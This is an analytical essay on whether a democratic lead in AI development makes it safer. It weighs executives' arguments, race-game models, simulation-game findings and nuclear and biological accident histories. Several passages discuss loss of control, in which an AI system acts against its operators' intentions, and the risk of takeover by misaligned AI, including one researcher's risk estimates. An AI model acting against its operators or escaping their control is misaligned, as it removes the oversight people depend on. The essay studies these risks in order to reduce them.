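# Does a lead by democracies make AI development safer?

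## The argument and what it predicts

The democratic-lead argument is the claim that developers will build artificial intelligence more safely if democracies, rather than authoritarian states, hold the technical lead. AI executives and American officials use it to support limits on chip sales to China, faster construction of data centres at home, and alliances that share AI technology. Its most prominent advocates are Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In their writing, "democracies" mainly means the United States and its allies, and "authoritarian states" mainly means China, the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories near the front of the field.

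A frontier model is among the most capable models at a given time. Training one takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which the industry calls compute. Most leading American developers keep their frontier models on their own servers and sell access to them. Chinese developers have more often published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This matters for safety because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back.

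"Safety" covers two worries. One is misuse, as when a criminal gets a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A developer's safety practice is what it does about either worry (testing, safeguards, outside review, disclosure). Many developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

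### How its advocates put it

Altman gave the argument its best-known slogan in a July 2024 *Washington Post* op-ed on "democratic AI". Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (2024) reports that he described two possible futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread the technology's benefits and open up access to it, and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench themselves. "There is no third option," he wrote. He asked for security strong enough to protect the lead, many more data centres and power plants, a policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and new institutions to set global norms. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" and complained that Washington was not serious enough.

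Very little of this concerns how carefully anyone builds AI. Altman credited the American political system with freeing companies and academics to research and innovate, which would explain why democracies are ahead but not why they would be cautious. He returned to the contrast in July 2026, as Stan reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026), while the industry was arguing over open-weight models. By then he stressed access and liberty. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* includes his argument that humanity has suffered lasting harm whenever it gave up freedom for security. In October, according to the summary in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he said AI could go wrong in two ways, through loss of control or through an excessive concentration of power in the name of safety. He wanted America to be ahead, but he did not want only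 Americans to benefit.

The fullest statement of the argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which sketches two scenarios. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and democracies write the rules. In the second, Washington does little, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing wins customers around the world with cheap systems that are good enough.

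Amodei has also made the case in his own name. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed binding safety tests at home and a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. In September, he called for developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that democracies can slow only by the size of their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) describes and disputes this limit in *The Race to What?*

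### Four claims

These statements run together four claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The regime claim is that democratic institutions make developers more careful. Anthropic argues that the political system where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms around it, and that those rules help determine whether the technology is safe. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI "and the societies that govern it". In early 2025, he told ChinaTalk, an interview podcast and newsletter, that Western companies "can all be brought under the same law", so each can take precautions knowing that its competitors must do the same. Even the threat of a law helps, in his view, because a company that behaves visibly worse than its peers invites regulators to act. He saw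 no equivalent between the United States and China, which have no common authority over them.

As evidence, Anthropic points out that Chinese developers publish fewer safety results and that their models refuse fewer dangerous requests. But Chinese developers differ from American ones in more than their government. By Anthropic's own account, they are behind and have much less compute, revenue and capital. A company in that position might skimp on testing whatever its government. To support the claim about regimes, a difference has to remain after controlling for company, resources and position in the race. The claim is also partly a forecast, because American lawmakers had not yet adopted mandatory outside testing or a government power to block dangerous releases when Amodei asked for both in June.

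The margin claim is that a lead gives the leader time, which it will use to work on safety. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei gave the example of a country that is two years ahead, uses six months to make sure its systems are safe, and is still eighteen months ahead. If the two sides are level, he said, both have good economic and military reasons to keep pushing, and there is "basically nothing preventing" them. Anthropic adds that close competition pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

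A country can gain a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei conceded that speeding up leaves less time for care, since dangerous capabilities then arrive sooner at home. This is why he strongly supports export controls, which widen the gap without requiring anyone in America to hurry. The argument in what is probably its strongest form is to restrict the rival's chips to gain time, then pass a law that obliges every domestic company to use that time well, so the plan does not depend on any executive's goodwill.

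Whether a national lead gives developers time to be careful depends on the law, because companies decide how to use that time. An American company may be two years ahead of Beijing but only two weeks ahead of a domestic competitor. Without a rule that binds both companies, one that used the two years to be careful would risk being overtaken at home. The margin claim therefore depends on the regime claim more than its advocates usually acknowledge.

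Supporters of a democratic lead also claim that the leader sets the world's rules. In Anthropic's good scenario, other countries build on American systems and join an American-led coalition, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate because it is weaker. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety go best when the American advantage is large. Amodei's coalition would grow by offering chips, medicines and mutual defence only to members. Even if all this is correct, whether development becomes safer depends on the content of the rules, because a leader with lax rules would spread them to other countries.

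### Repression and war

The remaining claim is that an authoritarian leader would use AI for repression and military dominance. Rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic argues that this need has limited how repressive they could be. Capable AI could remove that need. The company cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications. Amodei similarly argues that soldiers may refuse an unlawful order that a fleet of autonomous drones would carry out.

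The military half of the argument is about speed and scale. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Anthropic's example is its own April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had reached that level first, the Chinese government would have been able to use it first against American infrastructure. Officials have made a starker version of the argument. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026).

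All of this may be true, and it is a serious reason to care who leads, but it is a claim about how AI is used. A surveillance system that identifies every dissident in a province does what its operators want, and its developers may have tested it carefully. Loss of control means that a system does not do what its operators want, and a democracy with no wish to oppress anybody could suffer it by building carelessly. Amodei's September essay separates the two risks in a passage that Bauschard quotes. Amodei writes that Chinese projects will run the risk of AI that does not do what its developers want, which American companies take care to prevent, and that a Chinese project that escaped this danger could still give its backers military dominance over democracies. The first point is the regime claim, and the second would hold even if the first were false.

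The case about use can even favour making development less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing harder raises the chance of losing control of AI from 5 to 7 per cent and lowers the chance of an authoritarian victory from 30 to 20 per cent. Someone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should race, and someone who thinks loss of control more than five times worse should not. Racing makes development less safe on either view. A person can reasonably accept the added risk to help prevent an authoritarian victory, but the danger of such a victory is not evidence that racing adds no risk.

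The worry about how AI is used also applies to democracies. Amodei wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons within the United States and put new limits on bulk surveillance there. He doubts that anyone can safely entrust very capable AI entirely to governments or to companies.

### The critics

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the danger comes from the commercial race among American companies, and does not trust those companies, Anthropic included, to police themselves. Bauschard accepts that the United States must keep up with China but asks what the lead is in, and warns that an overwhelming lead could make Beijing think its chance to act was running out. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven assumptions in the company's paper, the first being that the next two years will decide the contest. The Toda Peace Institute's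 *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the central problem is that a catastrophic loss of control would harm members and non-members of Amodei's coalition alike. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes how a general concern about misuse of AI narrowed, around 2021 and 2022, into a concern about China.

Two other writers object to the policy of slowing down. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so countries that try to preserve their lead may obstruct the cooperation they hope to gain from it. Leavy (2026), by contrast, argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that American restraint simply helps China.

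### How large the lead is

Analysts usually measure the lead by counting the months between an American model first reaching a given level on a set of benchmarks and a Chinese model matching it. In May 2026 Anthropic put American systems "at least several months" ahead and called such estimates uncertain. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, judged it about equal at coding to the best public models of the first quarter of the year. That implies a delay of roughly four to six months.

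Ball's impression came from fairly limited use of the model. Dellinger also mentions benchmark results that reportedly put Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which would make the gap even smaller.

Among models that outsiders could test, the American lead in mid-2026 was probably a few months, though no precise figure deserves much trust. The gap between unreleased models is harder to know. According to Huxiu, Altman said in October that OpenAI's best unreleased models were far stronger than any Chinese company's best model, but this was an executive's description rather than a measurement. Chinese developers may also have stronger models than they publish, since Anthropic reports that they have begun to keep their best work proprietary.

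America's lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic says the lead in models is so much smaller because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distil American models.

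Measuring the lead in months suits the margin claim well, because it indicates how long the leader could wait before others caught up. Bauschard's question matters because the same measure is a poorer guide to military power, which depends on having capabilities the other side lacks, and also on factories and supply chains.

The current numbers fit poorly with the margin claim. If the United States used a quarter of its lead for safety, as in Amodei's example, a six-month lead would give about six weeks. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure would give three to six months. In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but a year is two to three times the delay that Ball's comparison implies. This is presumably why his plan also seeks coordination with China, in addition to slowing down within the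 lead.

This arithmetic may slightly overstate how much a delay would shorten the lead. If Chinese companies keep pace partly by copying American models, slowing the leader also slows the follower, and a month's delay would shorten the lead by less than a month. Nobody knows how much less. Still, a gap of a few months matches the bad scenario in Anthropic's paper, in which the race is neck and neck and, by the paper's own reasoning, companies cut corners.

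### Four predictions

The claims about rules and about repression concern what happens after someone has won, and they are hard to test in advance. The regime and margin claims are easier, because if they are true they should already have visible effects. They yield four predictions:

1. Companies in democracies have better safety practices than companies in authoritarian states.
2. Democratic governments oversee frontier models more effectively.
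3. Mistakes come to light sooner in democracies, and developers correct them sooner.
4. Developers who are ahead spend part of their lead on caution.

A comparison of American and Chinese companies should also account for how much companies within a single country differ. If the most careful and least careful American developers differ as much as the average American and average Chinese developers do, then the location of a company's headquarters is a poor predictor of its behavior.

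In the second prediction, effective oversight means that a government can find out about a dangerous model and act on what it finds. Anthropic holds that responsibility for AI should rest with elected governments, but that is a claim about legitimacy, and a reader can accept it without knowing whether elected governments would oversee AI well. An authoritarian state may well find it easier to stop a company. In comments that Dellinger reports, Ball was surprised that Beijing still permits the release of open-weight models as strong as Kimi K3, which assumes that Beijing could forbid it. The regime claim holds only if democracies are better at reducing risk, whatever their other merits.

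The third prediction holds only if failures become public and developers then change what they do. A free press and independent courts plausibly expose failures, though companies in democracies have trade secrets to protect too. It is less obvious that developers would respond by changing their practices, particularly when a competitor is close behind.

On the fourth, isolated acts of restraint are easy to find. Huxiu reports that OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed an internal alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The first case does not show that a lead over China affected the decision, and the second is a company's account of its own conduct. Better evidence would be that developers wait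 longer when they are further ahead and hurry when rivals get closer. Because the national lead is a few months, the events of 2026 can show only how companies behave when the lead is small. Evidence about what they would do with a two-year lead has to come from other sources, such as formal models of races and the history of earlier technologies.

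## What race models and simulation games predict

Several researchers have built mathematical models of races for dangerous technologies. Researchers can use such a model to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and which of those assumptions the conclusion depends on, but the model is not evidence about how real governments behave.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its system has a 70 per cent chance of working when switched on and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

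A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0, the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Depending on the version of the model, teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The case of two teams with full information takes only a few steps. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the rival has to make up the whole lead by skipping precautions, so its own safety level must be below s − lead. That number is also roughly what winning is worth to it, since it is the chance that its system works. If the rival stays behind, the leader's system works with probability s, and the rival gets s × (1 − enmity). Overtaking pays only if

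s − lead > s × (1 − enmity)

which simplifies to s > lead ÷ enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety level as far as lead ÷ enmity before the rival has a reason to overtake. If that number is above 1, the leader takes complete precautions.

With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the rival could win by cutting its own to just under 0.15. The rival would then have only about a 15 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, but at maximum enmity it gets nothing from losing, so it would take that chance. With a lead of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 per cent.

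In the model, a larger lead makes the race safer, consistent with the margin claim. But halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, which is the critics' point. A policy that widens the lead but also deepens hostility may therefore achieve nothing. If the lead goes from 0.25 to 0.5 while enmity goes from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.5. Whether export controls on chips have both effects is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

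In the model, Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead holds at maximum enmity, but a leader can slow down more when its rival is less afraid of its victory. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.25 takes precautions that slow it by 0.5, twice its lead, and still wins, because the rival would rather lose to a safe system than win with a dangerous one.

The model assumes that a narrow win is worth as much as a wide one, so the leader can use its lead only to improve safety. This assumption makes the claim that a larger lead improves safety look stronger than it is. A real company can also use a lead to gain customers and investors, and a real government can use it for military advantage, so both have reasons to keep some of it.

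The model does not include governments. If the two teams swapped countries, the leader would be exactly as careful as before, so the result supports having a large lead, whoever holds it. A democracy's lead is safer than an autocracy's only if regime type changes something in the model, such as how hostile the rivals are or how much they fear a disaster.

The lead in the model is the gap between the best team and the second best, whatever their nationality, so domestic rivals count too. Additional competitors raise the risk of disaster. The formula Armstrong and colleagues derive puts that risk at 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five, assuming full information, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

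### Luck, secrecy and the loser's mistakes

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states, so a higher score only raises the probability of winning. The size of that increase depends on what they call decisiveness. If one state is still ahead by 0.1 after its precautions have lowered its score, it wins about 62 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and over 99 per cent of the time at 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, their results converge on the lead ÷ enmity formula.

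More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety in them greatly improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures and researchers can see what it will take to finish. If so, the pressure to cut corners is greatest near the end, when the claim that a lead leaves margin for safety depends most on the leader's patience.

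In the model's limiting case, the state that is behind chooses a safety level equal to the leader's multiplied by 1 minus enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, it is half as careful as the leader, even though the two states differ only in capability. This is a formal reason, when comparing companies' safety practices, to control for their position in the race before attributing a difference to their countries' governments.

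What the rivals know about each other has a less obvious effect. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams at maximum enmity and the same spread of capabilities as before, the risk is then zero, compared with 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both teams know both. Teams that learn they are level cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when luck plays a larger part, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Rivals who learn that they are far apart stop competing so hard, and this outweighs the danger from rivals who learn that they are close.

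The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A lead doesn't reassure a country that doesn't know it is ahead, and it is hard to know who is ahead in AI when models are unreleased.

In the races described so far, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, which is surely closer to the truth for AI. Each side can then be harmed by the other's carelessness and benefits less from its own care, so both take fewer precautions. If neither side knows its own capability and enmity is at its maximum, the safety level can fall by half. A leader's caution does little to protect against a follower that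 loses control of its own system a few months later.

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do, by analogy with war, where democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties. Races among autocracies are therefore more dangerous in their model. But a democracy chooses a lower level of safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it has to respond to a less careful rival. So even if the assumption is true, close competition with China would remove some of democracies' safety advantage.

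### When a lead makes things worse

In these models, a longer lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one, as long as everyone can see it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents an exception. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

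If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. This fits the margin claim. If hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. The paper compares this to a footrace. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader can hope to win fairly, but one who is slightly behind may decide that cutting a corner is the only way to win. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before its rival causes an accident.

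A lead of a few months over a capable and mistrustful rival looks more like the dangerous case than the safe one. This is only a judgement about which case the real race resembles, because nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, it means that an argument for a two-year lead does not necessarily support a six-month one. The only result that holds in all three models is that less enmity never makes a race more dangerous.

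Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the total risk of disaster. In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states avoid the most powerful version of the technology as long as each use carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If research brings that risk below about 17 per cent, both states deploy it at every stage, and the total risk goes up. Only much larger improvements bring the total back down. When enmity is high the problem is smaller, because states that would deploy a dangerous system anyway are better off with a safer one.

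Work that makes a system somewhat safer can prompt its owner to release it, and can prompt the rival to do the same if the findings spread. This complicates the idea of using a lead for safety work. A leader could instead bargain with the follower. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside authority to enforce it.

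### Does racing defeat itself?

Other critics argue that a country that races for the sake of safety will undermine its own purpose. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as self-defeating. If, as the racers assume, whoever gets there first can dominate everyone else, the country in second place has a very strong reason to attack before that happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws on that paper for this danger and two others. The other two are that competition could loosen the restraints on AI and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in America.

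*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the choice of whether to race as a game. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) On the racers' view, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

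Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that mutual racing is worse than its supporters think, and they lower its value from 2 to 1. They list the risks of takeover by AI that does not share its developers' aims, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, and the gradual breakdown of institutions or loss of human influence. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the first. Speed also hurts alignment research, because researchers have half as long to study each generation of models if development goes twice as fast. And tests for dangerous capabilities are of little use to a developer that is under too much pressure to stop when a model fails them.

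These are good reasons to regret a race, but they do not change either side's best move. Against a rival that races, racing still earns 1 and holding back still earns 0. The argument needs a further assumption, such as that losing control is worse than losing to the rival. A country should then hold back even against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they are unsure what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent is racing. Another possible assumption is that racing alone is worth less than 3. Each side would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and the problem would become one of trust.

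They give several reasons why the prize may be smaller than it looks. An AI at level 30 might overpower a rival whose best is at level 15 but not one at level 29, so dominance may require a very large lead. Such a lead is hard to keep, because a government that expected to lose could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where the highest level stops well-resourced spies.

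Theft also weakens the margin claim. A rival that can steal a model to avoid being dominated can also steal it while the leader pauses to run tests, and then the pause does not make development safer. A leader can therefore use its lead for safety only if it first secures its models against theft.

Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down also slows safety research. This argument has some merit, but it is stronger against stopping early than against pausing once a powerful model exists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, also wrote in 2024 that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes China would not attack first and Washington would make safety a priority, and they see little sign that the Trump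 administration would do so.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the danger of preventive war is also open to doubt. Policymakers may regard superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, strikes on data centres might not end a programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. As evidence for the danger, they cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a threatened shift in the balance of power.

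The strongest reply in defense of the democratic-lead argument is that its advocates are not recommending this kind of race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as putting speed first, which gives a country two priorities, avoiding rules that slow its own developers and slowing down its competitors. Amodei's version includes binding tests at home, so it keeps only the second. This mostly answers the objection that racing neglects safety research, unless competitive rhetoric ends up defeating the domestic rules. The objection that racing provokes the other side still applies, because a country that feels another slowly cutting it off from the most important technology of the century has a motive for theft, sabotage or worse, however carefully the leader tests its models.

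### What a lead could buy

None of the models measures a lead in months, but months are easy to convert to a model's units. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 1 is just enough for the leader to take complete precautions when racing the most hostile rival. If complete precautions would take two extra years, a lead of 1 means two years, and a three-month lead is 0.125. The table gives the leader's safety level at maximum enmity under several invented assumptions of this kind.

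| Extra time that complete precautions take | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 years | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

How much a lead helps depends on how long it takes to make a very capable system safe, which nobody knows. If it takes six months, a one-year lead is enough and a second year adds nothing. If it takes four years, even a two-year lead leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

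One AI safety researcher's informal estimates follow a similar pattern. The researcher puts the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 per cent, and guesses that it would still be about 20 per cent if a company as careful as Anthropic were three months ahead. The researcher expects the risk to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, if it is used well, but does not think such a lead is likely. These guesses have no calculation behind them, but they suggest that the gap of a few months in mid-2026 is too short to make a careful leader safe, even in the view of someone who thinks leads matter.

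If AI systems take over most AI research, a lead in chips may matter more than a lead in months. A month could then bring as much progress as a year does now, so a three-month lead would be a much larger gap in capability. But cutting the computing power for new models to a fifth or a tenth might delay them by only a few weeks. A country with ten times its rival's computing power could use a tenth of its chips to match the computing power its rival devotes to capabilities, and use the rest for safety work. No law currently requires American companies to divide their chips this way.

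Some safety measures cost little compared with training a frontier model. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of rules then under discussion in California, New York and Washington, which would mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic capabilities and protect whistleblowers. He estimated that the tests would cost perhaps $25 million, against $25 billion or more to train a single frontier model. People at AI companies told him the full cost, including staff time and delay, might be about 1 per cent of the cost of training. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location. On his figures, an American advantage of 10 to 1 in computing power would shrink to about 9.8 to 1.

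Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If time gained rises with the logarithm of computing power, his 2 per cent amounts to three to six days. He probably overestimates the lead, since a large advantage in chips has put models only a few months ahead. A shorter lead would make the time lost even smaller. Policy on chip sales matters far more. He cites a projection that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

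This supports the case for regulation more than the margin claim. If adequate precautions take a week, a developer hardly needs a lead to take them, and "we must stay ahead first" is a poor excuse for skipping them. If they take many years, no plausible lead is enough, and only an agreement with the rival would help. A lead makes the difference when precautions take months or a couple of years. That estimate may well be right, but advocates of the argument seldom defend it, even though their case depends on it.

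### Playing the race out

Simulation games use human players instead of equations. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent as they compete to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Its findings come from structured interviews with the three senior facilitators about what they remembered of the games.

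Players running companies commonly assured governments that safety came first, then neglected it internally. Companies tended to side with their own governments, so two national blocs formed. Theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events in all the games. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. When one bloc was clearly losing, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system, the attack Katzke and Futerman warn about.

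The two governments behaved differently, but not in the way the regime claim would predict. Elections disrupted the long-term plans of players representing the United States, and changes of power sometimes set back AI policy. Players representing China were generally more consistent and, in the facilitators' judgement, more rational about reducing risk. China could nationalise its companies more easily, while the American side relied on partnerships with companies. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between rivals, usually imposed from above. Players often deceived each other even after agreeing to cooperate.

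Over the four years, the facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states.

This is not evidence that Beijing would handle AI more carefully than Washington. A participant playing the Chinese leadership acts on a personal idea of how Chinese leaders think, without their information, their domestic rivals or any consequences for being wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American participants struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, and Chinese politics is presumably harder for outsiders to imitate. The designers also built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players raced and often came close to catastrophe. The recurring patterns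 come from three facilitators' recollections, not from a count of how often each one occurred.

Simulation games are better at revealing possibilities that a two-player model leaves out, such as a company that tells its government one thing and does another. In that case, a national lead would do little for safety, because the government responsible for making companies use the time well would not know they were wasting it.

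## Whether democracies handled earlier dangerous technologies more safely

Democracies and the Soviet Union ran similar nuclear and biological programmes during the same decades, so comparing their records is a way to check whether democratic institutions make developers more careful. If they do, democracies should have had fewer accidents, or at least admitted to them sooner and fixed the causes faster.

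### Nuclear accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators failed at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed, then stuck open. A control room light showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, but the operators thought it had closed. They also misread other instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held almost all the radioactive material. The average dose to the two million people in the area was less than that from a chest X-ray.

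During a test at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986, operators let the reactor's power fall too low, withdrew most of the control rods to raise it again, and disabled several safety systems. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite sections on the rods briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The reactor, which had no full containment building, exploded. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of eventual cancer deaths run into the thousands.

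In both countries, someone knew about the problem before the accident. Operators at an Ohio plant had faced the same stuck valve in 1977 and made the same mistake, and an engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues in writing. The company did not pass the warning on to Three Mile Island. Soviet engineers had measured the effect of the control rods' graphite sections at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, but the designers did not change the rods, and the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous they could be.

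The two governments differed much more in how they responded afterwards. A local radio station reported the trouble at Three Mile Island within about five hours, although the company played it down. Seven months later, a presidential commission published its findings, which criticised the regulator and the company as well as the operators. After Chernobyl, Soviet authorities took about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town and almost three days to tell the country, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Soviet engineers modified their other reactors of the same type over the next few years, but officials mostly blamed the operators, and a Soviet commission did not fully describe the design flaws until 1991.

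Chernobyl's reactor was also a more dangerous type, so comparing it with Three Mile Island does not isolate the effect of government. Two accidents in 1957 make a better comparison because both happened at military plutonium plants in countries hurrying to build bombs. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, in the Urals. Eleven days later, workers at Windscale, in north-west England, discovered a fire in a reactor that had no containment building. The British government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland, so people knew about the fire within days. But Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, withheld the full inquiry report, partly because he feared it would endanger an agreement to share nuclear secrets with the United States. Soviet officials moved about ten thousand people off the contaminated land over two years without telling them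 why.

| Accident | When the public first heard | When a fuller official account came out |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | 1976, from an exiled Soviet scientist | 1989 |
| Windscale, 1957 | Within days | 1988 |
| Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 (a US bomber broke up with two hydrogen bombs aboard) | The same day | 2013, when a 1969 assessment emerged that one switch had prevented a detonation |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The same morning | Seven months later |
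| Sverdlovsk, 1979 (anthrax leak) | Within a year, from émigrés | 1992 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Almost three days later | 1991 |

In every case, democracies disclosed that something had happened much sooner than the Soviet Union did. But in the two military cases, they took about as long as the Soviet Union, or longer, to disclose how bad it had been. A full account came out quickly only in the case of the civilian plant, which had an independent regulator and reporters at the gate.

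### Biological weapons

The strongest historical evidence that democracies handle dangerous technologies more safely is probably the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Congressional hearings and public anger had helped, especially after a nerve agent test in Utah appeared to have killed thousands of sheep.

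The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons and then expanded its programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reconstructed the programme's history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), largely from interviews with people who had worked in it. Tens of thousands of people took part, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent Western scientists found that explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

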